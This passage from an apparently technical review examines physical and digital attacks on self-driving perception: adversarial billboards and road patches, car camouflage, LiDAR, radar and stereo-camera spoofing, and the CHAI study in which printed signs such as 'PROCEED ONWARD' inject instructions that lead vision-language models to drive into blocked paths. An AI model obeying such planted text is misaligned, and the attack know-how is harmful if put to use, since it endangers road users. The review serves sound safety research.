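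The attack perturbed 97 numbers that conventional software had computed from the sensor data, not the camera images themselves. These numbers describe the car's motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users. Without an attack, the predicted position at the end of the path was within 10 centimetres of the true one. A single gradient-sign step increased this error to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres, and a ten-step search to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres. None of the three types of network was consistently more robust than the others.

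Mohan and colleagues allowed every number to change by up to 0.05, whatever it measured. That is 5 centimetres for the car's distance from the lane centre. If the software expresses lane curvature per metre, the same change turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the large errors may therefore be reasonable responses to a description of a very different road. An attacker with this much access could also change the planned path directly.

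### How far the results apply to robotaxis

The evidence here is too thin to support the claim by Fernandez and colleagues that weaknesses found in simulation reliably transfer to physical systems. The simulated agents had learned to drive in CARLA, and from little data by commercial standards. Going by the frame counts that Zeng and colleagues give, Transfuser was trained on about 32 hours of driving and SimLingo on about 215. Even within CARLA, lighting easily changes how a pattern looks. Wong and colleagues had to adjust their patches because the simulator's daylight bleached the colours, and a reflection was enough to defeat JackZebra.

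Additional sensors don't automatically protect a car from these attacks. Transfuser and Interfuser still had collisions when Sahu and colleagues attacked their cameras, even though their LiDAR data was intact. In these agents, a learned network combines the two sensors, so a false image can still influence the result. Interfuser's safety controller and TCP's GPS rule instead act on the network's output after the attack has affected it. Waymo's check of each planned path is a more elaborate safeguard of this type, and none of these experiments included anything comparable.

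The CARLA agents received GPS points along their route but had no detailed map of the lane edges. Such a map would help against some attacks, because a car could use it to reject a path that crosses the edge of the road, even when the camera records black lines there.

A diverted car, by contrast, stays on the road and mostly follows the rules, so a check on lanes and traffic law would find little wrong, but its position would reveal the attack. CARLA's standard scoring already flags a car that strays more than 30 metres from its planned route, and a robotaxi company could use the same test to alert its remote staff without using the cameras. The staff would have until the next junction or two to stop the car. When an attack pushes a car out of its lane within a second or two, no remote operator can react in time, and only the car's own checks can prevent a crash.

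## Experiments with printed and painted objects

An attacker who prints a pattern and puts it beside the road doesn't have to break into the car, but has much less control over what the network receives. A digital attack can change every pixel, and the changes reach the network exactly as the attacker computed them. A printed pattern fills only part of the picture, and the printer, daylight, lens and camera chip can all change how it looks. Researchers have nevertheless studied physical attacks about as often as digital ones. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on the vision of robots and vehicles and classifies 14 of them as physical, including some tested only in a simulator. Of those 14, 8 assume white-box knowledge.

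### What a printed pattern has to survive

*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the difficulties of carrying out an attack with a pattern on a roadside billboard. As the car approaches, the billboard grows in the camera's image and appears at a sharper angle. Its colours look different in sunshine, under cloud and at dusk. A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can, and a camera doesn't register very faint changes. The attacker also has no control over the background, which shifts from frame to frame.

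By the linear estimate used earlier for digital attacks, a billboard's effect depends heavily on how much of the picture it covers. In one of the recorded scenes, the billboard covers 0.4 percent of the picture at first and 1.7 percent at the end, or about 195 and 850 of the 49,152 input values in the worked example. Suppose the pattern changes each of these values by half of full brightness, which anyone would notice, and every change pushes the steering the same way. The steering output, on its scale from -1 to 1, then moves by 0.1 at first and by 0.4 at the end. A digital attack on the whole frame moves it by 0.4 with changes of only two brightness steps. A printed pattern therefore has to be conspicuous, and its effect should grow as the car gets closer.

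To make one pattern work from many positions, researchers train it on many views at once. The software inserts the pattern into a large set of images as the camera would see it from each distance and angle, and searches for the pattern that causes the largest total error. DeepBillboard's objective is:

maximise over p: Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + Pᵢ(p)), yᵢ)

Here p is the printed pattern, xᵢ is one frame from a recorded drive past the billboard, and Pᵢ(p) is the pattern as it would appear in that frame. The network's steering output is f, the correct steering angle is yᵢ, and L measures the error. Other researchers generate the views artificially with random shifts, rotations and brightness changes, a method called Expectation over Transformation.

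The result is a universal perturbation confined to one object, so its effects in different views can again cancel each other out. DeepBillboard reduces this problem. For each frame, it changes only the pixels that most affect the steering error in that frame, and it generally keeps a set of changes only if they increase the total error over all frames.

### Billboards beside the road

Zhou and colleagues tested DeepBillboard on a straight campus road with a 6-by-4-foot billboard. They filmed the billboard from a car at 10 miles per hour, computed the patterns from these videos, then printed them and pasted them onto the billboard. Then they drove past at 20 miles per hour, filming from 100 feet away until the car had passed. A remake of DAVE-2 processed the new video afterwards. The table gives the average steering error that the team expected from the digital images, the average error in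 the new video, and the share of frames with an error above 19.8 degrees.

| Light and intended direction | Expected error | Measured error | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny, right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |
| Dusk, left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |

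All six patterns steered the network in the intended direction on average, so the effect survived printing and a real camera. However, the measured error was only 32 to 77 percent of the expected value, although Zhou and colleagues write that it was often only slightly smaller than expected.

In total, the steering error exceeded 19.8 degrees in 268 of 900 frames. The team considers an error that large dangerous because it would move the car one metre off course within a third of a second. That calculation assumes that the car immediately travels in the direction of the steering angle. If the angle refers to the steering wheel, the front wheels of the example car used earlier would turn by only 1.3 degrees, and the car would move about 4 centimetres sideways in that time.

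A steering error is more serious if it lasts. The car takes 3.4 seconds to cover the 100 feet. If the error stayed at its measured average from the start and the network didn't correct it, the example car would move 0.735 metres sideways, enough to leave a highway lane, after 1.3 seconds in the strongest case and 3.0 seconds in the weakest. The experiment can't show whether the network would have steered back, because a person drove the car in a straight line throughout.

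DeepBillboard's patterns are easy to see. In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) tried to produce a sign that looks like an ordinary advertisement. Their method trains a generator against a discriminator, as Deng and colleagues did for digital images, but it measures the steering error over a 20-frame video, and the generator must produce one sign that works for the whole video.

The team compared PhysGAN's sign with a perturbation computed from the middle frame alone. In one recorded scene, a DAVE-2 model's root-mean-square error was 10.3 degrees with PhysGAN's sign and 4.0 degrees with the single-frame version. This supports training over many views, although the two attacks also used different search methods.

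The physical test used two printed advertisements, one for a smartwatch and one for a restaurant chain. The largest steering error in any single frame was 19.17 degrees, which the paper's introduction describes as an average. Averaged over the 20 frames of each drive, the error was 7.2 degrees for the smartwatch advertisement and 4.8 degrees for the restaurant advertisement. For the restaurant advertisement, the error averaged less than one degree over the first nine frames and reached its maximum in the last frame. The errors therefore grew as the car approached the sign, which is consistent with the linear estimate.

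The steering network was also an easy target in one respect, because Kong and colleagues had trained it on videos of the same road with the original sign in place, which gave it little data from other surroundings.

They also approximated a closed-loop test. A person drove at 5 miles per hour and turned the wheel according to the network's calculated error, holding each angle for about a second. The car reached the kerb after 10 seconds, having strayed 1.5 metres from its path. With the original advertisement, it strayed at most 0.47 metres. At that speed, the driver has plenty of time to turn the wheel fully between frames, whereas a car at normal speed would cover the same distance in a few seconds. The test shows that the errors can add up and take a car off the road, but it doesn't show that a self-driving car would make them quickly enough to leave the road.

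A billboard can mislead a steering network only if the roadside appears in the network's input images. Of the four networks in DeepBillboard's digital tests, the one trained on images cropped to the road surface was the hardest to fool, with an average error of 0.44 degrees in one scene. Lane-centering software crops the image in a similar way before detecting lane lines, so an attacker has to put the pattern on the road.

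### How the dirty road patch works

Sato and colleagues designed their patch for one stretch of road and made it look like a dirty repair. Because the car can change its steering only slightly between frames, the patch must mislead the lane detection in many frames in a row. When the patch bends the detected lane to the left, the car moves left and the camera sees the patch from a new position, a difficulty that the billboard studies largely avoided. If the attacker optimises the patch on the original recording, the patch will suit views that the camera no longer has once the attack starts to work.

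The optimisation takes thousands of steps, so the attacker can't drive the road again for each one. Building an accurate copy of the road in a simulator would also take a lot of work. Sato and colleagues instead calculate the later frames from a single recording of the road without the patch. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The software converts a recorded frame into an overhead view, inserts the patch at the right place and scale, and converts the result back into the driver's view.
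2. OpenPilot's lane detection and controller process this image and produce a steering command.
3. The kinematic bicycle model uses the command to calculate the car's position and heading at the next frame.
4. The software shifts and rotates the next recorded frame to show the road from that position, and the process starts again.

Warping the recorded frames produces the images that the car would record while the patch pulls it off course. NVIDIA used much the same method to test DAVE-2. The warped images have gaps at their edges, but lane detection uses only the central part. In an example from Sato and colleagues, that part is still complete when the car is one metre off its recorded path and turned by 10 degrees.

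Gradients can't pass through the controller, so Sato and colleagues bend the path it follows between the detected lane lines. They also had to rebuild the step that fits curves to the detected points so that gradients could pass through it. They penalize bright changes to keep the patch inconspicuous.

In each round, the software calculates how every frame would change the patch and averages these changes in the overhead view, giving more weight to frames in which the patch looks larger. It then updates the patch and recalculates the car's path, because the new patch moves the car differently. The team also added random errors to the car's movement and blurred the patch, so that it would still work if the car didn't move exactly as predicted.

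### How well the patch worked

The main test used recordings of a Toyota RAV4 in California. Sato and colleagues selected 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads, and computed one patch to push the car left and another to push it right, giving 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it pushed the car out of its lane within the 2.5 seconds allowed for a driver to react.

With the strictest limit on the patch's brightness, the attack succeeded in 97.5 percent of the 80 scenarios and took an average of 0.903 seconds to move the car out of its lane. With two looser limits, it succeeded in every scenario and took an average of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds. An average driver would not have time to react before the car left its lane.

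In this test, software inserted the patches into the recordings, so no car drove over one. The motion model used in designing the patches also calculated the car's path, so an error in that model could make the attack look more effective than it is. To check for this, the team disturbed the simulated car's position. The attack still succeeded at least 95 percent of the time when the car was, on average, one metre from its predicted position.

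Sato and colleagues compared their patch with two simpler attacks to test whether the motion model improved the attack. One applied Expectation over Transformation to a single frame, using random positions and viewing angles. The other used whichever straight white line across the same area worked best. The table gives the success rates for different lengths of the altered area.

| Length | Dirty road patch | Many views of one frame | White line |
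|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 metres | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 metres | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 metres | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Sato and colleagues attribute the difference to the motion model, but their patch was also trained on many recorded frames, while the competing attack was trained on only one. Training an attack on the whole recording without the motion model, as DeepBillboard does, would have been a better test of how much the model contributes. In the white-line tests, simple markings had little effect on OpenPilot when real lane lines were present, unless the markings were very long.

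The patches for the main test were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, so an attacker would need to cover a considerable stretch of road without anyone removing the patch. Even with the most visible version, fewer than 25 percent of the 100 participants in a study said they would take over from the car before the attack took effect. With the two subtler versions, fewer than 15 percent said they would take over at 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, about the same as for a clean repair patch. Participants looking for hazards are probably more alert than a driver who has used lane centering for an hour, so these shares may overstate how many drivers would react.

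The patch transferred between models much better than the faint perturbations of Deng and colleagues. Sato and colleagues attacked three versions of OpenPilot's lane detection that differed greatly in design, and succeeded at least 90 percent of the time when they knew the version. When they used a patch made for one version against another, they succeeded 63 percent of the time on average. A strong pattern on the road may leave more room for error than a change of a few brightness steps. But all three versions came from the same company, so the result is weak evidence about how well a patch would transfer to a Tesla or a Cadillac.

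### From printed patch to real car

Sato and colleagues then tested printing, driving and the car's safety functions in separate experiments. For the printing test, they built a 1:12-scale paper road and placed OpenPilot's camera device in front of it. With the printed patch, OpenPilot requested a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted by the digital calculation. Without the patch, it requested 0.9 degrees to the right.

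The patch also worked from 45 camera positions and under 12 lighting conditions, from about the brightness of sunrise to that of an overcast midday. Direct sunlight is far brighter than any of these, and the test didn't include rain or a worn road surface. The camera stood still, so the test measured single steering decisions rather than steering over a whole drive.

For the driving test, the team ran OpenPilot in closed loop in the LGSVL simulator, so the patch could affect a moving car. The car hit a concrete barrier on a simulated highway and an oncoming truck on a local road. It crashed in every run on both roads, with 10 runs from each of 18 starting positions. However, the patch was 70 metres long, about twice the length of the longest one in the main test.

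The team also tested whether a real car's other safety functions would prevent a collision. They installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry, placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane on a little-used dead-end road and drove at about 28 miles per hour. The car hit the boxes in all 10 trials with the attack and in none of the 10 without it.

In these trials, the team replaced the output of OpenPilot's lane detection with an attack trace recorded in the simulator, rather than placing a patch on the road. The trials therefore show what the car does once its lane detection has failed, but not whether a printed patch would cause that failure on a real road.

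The car's other safety functions didn't help. The lane-departure warning relied on the same false lane lines and gave no alert. The collision warning sounded in 5 of the 10 trials, on average only 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated, which Sato and colleagues attribute to cautious settings meant to avoid unnecessary braking. The use of a cardboard box as the obstacle may also have mattered, because it reflects much less radar than a car does.

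Some evidence supports each step from printed patch to collision, but no experiment tested all the steps together. Sato and colleagues explain that they had no private test site and that OpenPilot wouldn't engage below 28 miles per hour. They also found no other production system with open code to test.

The main results apply to OpenPilot 0.7.0, which comma.ai released in December 2019. The company's engineers have since further reduced their system's reliance on lane lines. In 2025, Goff and colleagues at comma.ai described a driving model that learns its path from human driving, without hand-coded rules, and ran it in a driver-assistance system on real roads. An attack on such a model would have to bend the learned path directly, and a patch designed to bend lane lines may have much less effect. But a model that outputs a path doesn't need the awkward curve-fitting step, which could simplify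 the attacker's calculation.

### Signs that a model obeys

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language models with signs that anyone can read, unlike road patches, whose patterns mean nothing to a person. A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in words, so it can relate a sign saying "Proceed" to what the car should do next. The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in material that a language model processes, and the model follows it as if it came from its user.

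The method first uses another language model to propose short phrases, and gives it feedback on which ones changed the target model's decision. It then searches through combinations of these phrases and different colours, favouring ones similar to those that have already worked. The attacker doesn't need the target model's weights, but does need to query it many times and know its developer's standing instructions.

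For the driving test, Burbano and colleagues used DriveLM, a research system in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about the car's surroundings and then selects an action. They ran it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, and with the open model InternVL2.5. The team digitally added the signs to images from recorded drives. An attack succeeded if the model output the action the attacker wanted.

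With the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 81.8 percent of cases on the images used to design them and 81.9 percent on new images, compared with about 2 percent without a sign. InternVL chose it in 51 percent of cases on the new images with a sign, but also in 33 percent without one, so much of its apparent vulnerability was due to poor driving rather than the signs.

In CHAI, the model usually reads the scene correctly but gives too much weight to the sign, whereas a pixel attack makes a network misread the scene. In one example, GPT-4o recognised pedestrians and traffic but still chose to turn left into the crossing because of a sign. The attack also worked in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English. Burbano and colleagues think that GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL on new images because it reads text better, which would mean that better perception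 alone won't solve the problem.

The words on a sign usually matter more than its appearance. In a test with a drone looking for a police car, badly chosen words never worked on GPT-4o, while well-chosen words in plain colours worked 87 percent of the time. The difference was smaller for DriveLM. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, optimising only the colours worked 58 percent of the time, optimising only the words 66 percent, and optimising both 84 percent. The influence of colour suggests that these models don't treat a sign purely as text, but nobody has fully explained it.

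Burbano and colleagues also argue that pixel patches work less well against such models, but their evidence is thin. They tried a patch on a third model, LLaVA, and only on images of a drone choosing a roof to land on. The patch succeeded in 10 percent of cases when it covered 5.5 percent of the picture, and in 40 percent when it covered 64 percent. Since both the model and the task differ from those in the driving test, these figures can't be compared directly with CHAI's 81.8 percent.

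The team then printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic car in a university building. Another robotic car blocked the way, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o's decision was to proceed in 88 percent of cases with the sign on the car ahead, and in 93 percent with the sign beside the route. For InternVL, the rates were 54 and 42 percent. Without a sign, they were 4 percent for GPT-4o and 17 percent for InternVL. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that the car might collide if it moved forward, but its conclusion, based on the words "PROCEED ONWARD", was that it was safe to do so.

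These rates come from photographs the robot's camera took under different conditions, so they measure decisions rather than collisions. The team removed both the sign and the object carrying it for the comparison without an attack. Using a sign with harmless words instead would have shown more clearly how much of the effect came from the instruction.

### Why CHAI says little about cars on sale

Neither GPT-4o nor InternVL was built to drive a car, and DriveLM is a research system. UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the research, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), therefore says only that self-driving cars "may be vulnerable". In it, Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, describes vision-language models as an important part of future robots.

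Press reports differ in how clearly they distinguish these experiments from real traffic. The Decoder's headline, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, sounds like a finding about real traffic, but the article names no production car and describes the same recorded images and small robot. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) writes that the attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing vehicles. A source at a self-driving company told him in February 2026 that no production car was yet controlled by a vision-language model alone.

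Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many manufacturers, gave Ismail a similar answer. The company said the attack would matter only if a car relied entirely on one such model for sensing and control, whereas its own system combines several models with separate safety rules. Mobileye has a commercial interest in saying this, but the technical point is sound, because a command to drive into a crossing has much less effect if another part of the software detects the pedestrians and can override it.

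The same reasoning applies to Waymo's Gemini-derived model, because the car checks each planned path separately. But as with JackZebra, this check would give little reason to reject a safe and legal diversion. The car also cannot ignore all written instructions, because roadworks and emergencies often require it to follow temporary signs.

### A car painted to disappear

Most of the attacks so far target a single camera, but current research systems often combine images from six or more. The software converts these images into one overhead map, called a bird's-eye-view representation, and uses it to detect vehicles and plan a path. Some cameras may not see a pattern on one side of an object, and a pattern that causes an error in one camera's view may not cause one in the combined map.

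*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) targets the overhead map that driving software builds from several camera views. It presents BEVCA, a camouflage that covers a whole car and is designed to make other vehicles' software overlook it. For each simulated scene, the researchers produced one set of images with the camouflaged car and another without any car. They then adjusted the camouflage to make the two overhead maps as similar as possible where the car had stood.

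Restricting the comparison to that place was essential, because the car fills only about 3 percent of the map. When Lyu and colleagues compared the whole map, the camouflage had almost no effect. They measured the effect by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a model finds more of the cars with fewer false detections. BEVFormer-base, the model they used to design the camouflage, scored 0.618 with normal paint, 0.612 when they compared the whole map and 0.191 when they compared only that place.

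The camouflage also lowered the scores of four models that Lyu and colleagues hadn't used to design it. The smallest drop was from 0.514 to 0.381 and the largest from 0.721 to 0.285. It transferred much better than the faint perturbations Bouzidi and colleagues tested between different planners, although these four models belong to the same family as the original.

For the physical test, the team printed the camouflage, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car with a six-camera platform. They did the same with CNCA, an earlier camouflage designed to fool single-camera detectors. An attack counted as successful if a model detected the car in its normal paint but not with the camouflage.

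| Model | Attacker's knowledge | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | White-box | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | Black-box | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | Black-box | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | Black-box | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The knowledge column refers to BEVCA. Its average success rate on the three black-box models was 51.18 percent, slightly higher than on the model it was designed for. The two BEVDet models build their overhead map by a different method, so this result is stronger evidence of transfer than the simulation. CNCA did best against the same model as BEVCA, which suggests that some models have trouble with any unusual paint.

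A car counted as "no longer detected" may still have been detected, but in the wrong place. A detection counts only if the volume shared by the predicted box and the box marking the car's real position is at least half of their combined volume. For a car 4.9 metres long, a box of the right size fails if it is 1.7 metres too far forward or back. A driving system would still brake for a vehicle in roughly that place. The paper shows examples in which the car disappears completely, but the success rates don't separate these from misplaced boxes.

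Retraining helped in simulation. After Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 500 samples with the camouflage, BEVFormer-base recovered from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its original score. BEVFormer-small recovered only from 0.285 to 0.479, well below its original 0.721. The test used the same camouflage as the retraining, so it doesn't show how well the retrained models would perform against a new one designed against them.

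Lyu and colleagues tested only what the models perceived, and no car drove towards the Audi. To cause a collision, the camouflage would have to hide the Audi until the following car could no longer brake in time. Hiding it in half of the images might not be enough, because driving software usually tracks vehicles over time and can bridge short gaps. But if the misses come in long runs, for instance at certain distances or angles, the Audi could still go undetected for several dangerous seconds at an average miss rate of 50 percent.

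## Attacks on sensor signals and on sensor fusion

In sensor spoofing, an attacker sends light, radio waves or sound at a sensor so that it produces a false measurement. A printed pattern instead changes the scene in front of the camera, which the camera still records correctly. LiDAR and radar are vulnerable to spoofing because both measure distance from the echo of their own signal, and a signal from another source can be taken for an echo.

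### False echoes in LiDAR

A LiDAR times an infrared laser pulse on its way to an object and back, so:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

A LiDAR pulse takes 200 nanoseconds to reach a car 30 metres away and return. If an attacker's stronger pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the LiDAR records a point at 15 metres instead. An injection attack uses such pulses to add points where there is no object. A removal attack overwrites an object's real echoes, so the object disappears from the point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points the LiDAR produces with each scan.

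An attacker must know where the LiDAR is pointing at every moment to inject a believable object, and newer models prevent this by randomizing the timing of their pulses. Hiding a real object can work without that knowledge, because the attacker floods the sensor with pulses. Some newer LiDARs send their pulses in pairs and ignore returning pulses that don't have the right gap between them. Manufacturers introduced this technique, called pulse fingerprinting, to keep nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another, but it also makes spoofing harder. A fast enough stream of false pulses can still match the gap by chance.

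*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reported tests at up to 60 kilometres per hour, while earlier experiments on moving vehicles had reached only 5. On a private road, a car with a LiDAR on its roof drove towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside device attacked the sensor from up to 110 metres away. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. The attacks in the table took place at 60 kilometres per hour. Only the second LiDAR, the AT128, uses pulse fingerprinting.

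| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

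The attack clearly worked against the Livox Horizon. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 kilometres per hour, excluding reaction time. If a car at that speed first detected a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and took half a second to react, it would hit them at about 39 kilometres per hour.

The result for the AT128 is weaker than the success rates suggest. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. The attack has a clear effect only beyond 30 metres, where a car at this speed still has just enough room to stop once the pedestrian reappears. The team attributes the drop at short range to its device, which occasionally failed to pick up the LiDAR's signal.

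In a separate test, the team attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. With the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at 5 kilometres per hour. In the injection test, it braked from 15 kilometres per hour to a stop for a wall that existed only in the LiDAR data, and it stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The injection worked because the vehicle's LiDAR was an older model with a predictable scan. The team had no site where it could safely test a self-driving vehicle at high speed, so the 60-kilometre-per-hour results cover only what the detection software missed and leave open how a car would have reacted.

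### Mirrors, interference and false positions

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that misleads a LiDAR with mirrors beside the road instead of a laser. If a mirror deflects a pulse onto another object and the echo returns the same way, the LiDAR measures the full path length but places the point along the pulse's original direction, behind the mirror. With a mirror 10 metres away and an object 5 metres from the mirror, the false point appears at 15 metres. A mirror can also deflect pulses away from a real obstacle, which then returns no echo.

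The mirrors, which cost about 60 dollars, created phantom obstacles that caused an experimental vehicle running Autoware to brake. Pulse fingerprinting should offer no protection against this attack, because the returning light is the LiDAR's own. But the attacker can't switch a mirror on for one particular car or move the phantom as the car approaches.

Electromagnetic interference disturbs the sensor's electronics rather than its light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an attack meant to hide the attacker's own car from a car moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour. It succeeded in 87.2 percent of 500 frames when the distance varied and in 83.5 percent of 200 frames when the angle varied. The attacker had to be within 4 metres, closer than most cars follow one another at speed.

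Some vehicles also use LiDAR to work out their own position by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. If the estimated position is off by 2 metres, the car will drive 2 metres from its planned path, even if it detects every obstacle correctly. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of several metres on a ground robot. Injecting false points worked better than removing real ones in simulation, but removal worked better on the robot, because the attackers could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports a success rate of nearly 100 percent against three positioning algorithms, again with robot-like equipment rather than a car.

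### Radar targets that aren't there

A car's radar transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily for a short time, called a chirp. When the echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × frequency difference / (2 × rate of rise)

Suppose the frequency of a radar's signal rises by 20 megahertz every microsecond. An echo from a car 30 metres away arrives after 0.2 microseconds, so its frequency is 4 megahertz lower than that of the signal the radar is then sending. If an attacker's imitation arrives 0.1 microseconds later than the real echo, the radar detects another object at 45 metres. The radar calculates speed from changes between successive chirps, so the attacker also has to imitate those changes to make the false car convincing.

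Car radars can interfere with each other by accident because they share the band between 76 and 81 gigahertz. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (2026) notes that signals from nearby vehicles can resemble real reflections and create false targets. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to deal with false echoes even if nobody attacks their cars.

The 2025 survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* describes an attack that used inexpensive hardware to falsify a radar's distance measurements, with a margin of 10 metres either way. Another attack falsified distance and speed at the same time. Most early attacks required the attacker to know the radar's settings. MadRadar, a black-box attack that researchers at Duke University presented in 2024, instead estimates the settings while the radar is running. It can add, hide or move objects in the radar's output.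 Duke University announced the work in *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*.

The attacker's position matters more here than in an attack that uses a printed sign. According to *Who is in Control?* (2020), the attacker has to be close enough to receive the radar's signal and within the radar's field of view, which typically extends 10 degrees to either side. At 50 metres, the field of view is about 18 metres wide. It includes the vehicle ahead and the edge of a straight road, but a roadside attacker soon falls outside it as the car moves forward.

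Placing a false object in the intended lane is also difficult. In *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Zhou and Yan simulated an attack that chooses both the distance and the direction of the false object. The average errors were 0.45 metres in distance and 2.67 degrees in direction. At 50 metres, an error of 2.67 degrees shifts the object 2.3 metres sideways, enough to move a false car from the middle of the victim's lane into the next one.

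These radar experiments measured false readings. They say much less than the LiDAR tests about whether a self-driving car would brake or crash.

### Stripes that change the distance

Cameras don't send out a signal, so the attacker has to disturb the incoming light or the camera itself. Sound can shake the image stabiliser, and electromagnetic interference can corrupt the picture. Sahu and colleagues simulated both effects. A laser can also create misleading patterns in the image, as Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blinded by the Beam*. But invisible light is hard to use against a car because automotive cameras have filters that block most infrared. Khan and colleagues point out that a beam strong enough to get through may just saturate the image.

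A much simpler attack works on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two lenses placed side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. If the lenses are B metres apart, the focal length is F pixels and the shift is s pixels, then:

distance = F × B / s

The software finds s by matching a patch in the left image to one in the right image. On a surface with regular stripes, several patches match almost equally well, and the software may pick the neighbouring stripe. Suppose F × B is 84 and an object is 10 metres away, so that s is 8.4 pixels. A 4-pixel matching error puts the object at either 19.1 or 6.8 metres. The error is larger in the far direction because distance is inversely proportional to s.

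In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can control this error precisely with simple repeating patterns, because pixel sampling and image correction influence which match the system selects. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The attack also affected a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. Because the attack exploits the matching process, the attacker doesn't need to know a network's weights.

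For the driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Projecting it for half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The tests at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour took place in the CARLA simulator. When an obstacle seems closer than it is, the car stops needlessly and endangers the traffic behind. Making the obstacle seem farther away could delay necessary braking, which would be worse for the people in the car, but the driving test did not demonstrate this.

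In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), project leader Sara Rampazzi says the same errors "can also happen naturally", for example at a striped fence. Manufacturers can therefore find the fault in ordinary testing. Systems that estimate distance from a single camera don't make this error because they have no second image to mismatch.

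### A film over the sensor

Some attacks involve physically tampering with the car's sensors. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented what they call a perspective-shift attack, in which the attacker sticks a film over a LiDAR or a camera. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that both sensors are accessible from outside and that few owners check them for tape.

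The name suggests that the film changes the direction from which light seems to come. A LiDAR would then measure the right distance but assign it to the wrong direction. If the film bent the light by one degree, a car 50 metres ahead would appear about 0.9 metres to one side, possibly in the wrong lane. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack, in which scratches on the camera lens distort the estimated distance.

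A film or scratch on a sensor travels with the car, so the attacker doesn't have to track the sensor as it moves, which was the hardest part of the LiDAR experiment at 60 kilometres per hour. But the attacker can't choose when the error occurs, and the evidence stays on the car. A robotaxi operator that inspects its sensors every day would probably find a film sooner than a private owner.

### What sensor fusion can and can't prevent

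All these attacks start with one kind of sensor, but many self-driving cars combine several. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection software, and the car compares the results. For example, it projects a bounding box from the LiDAR onto the camera image and checks whether it overlaps enough with a box from the camera. In early fusion, the car combines the data before detecting anything. It might project each LiDAR point onto the image, attach the visual features found there, and pass the combined points to one network. Many recent models use an intermediate form, in which separate networks extract features from each sensor's data and another network merges them.

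With late fusion, an attack on one sensor may fail. If the LiDAR detects a pedestrian but the camera shows an empty road, the car can reject the pedestrian as an error. But rejecting objects that only one sensor detects also makes it easier to hide a real pedestrian, because the attacker has to fool only one sensor.

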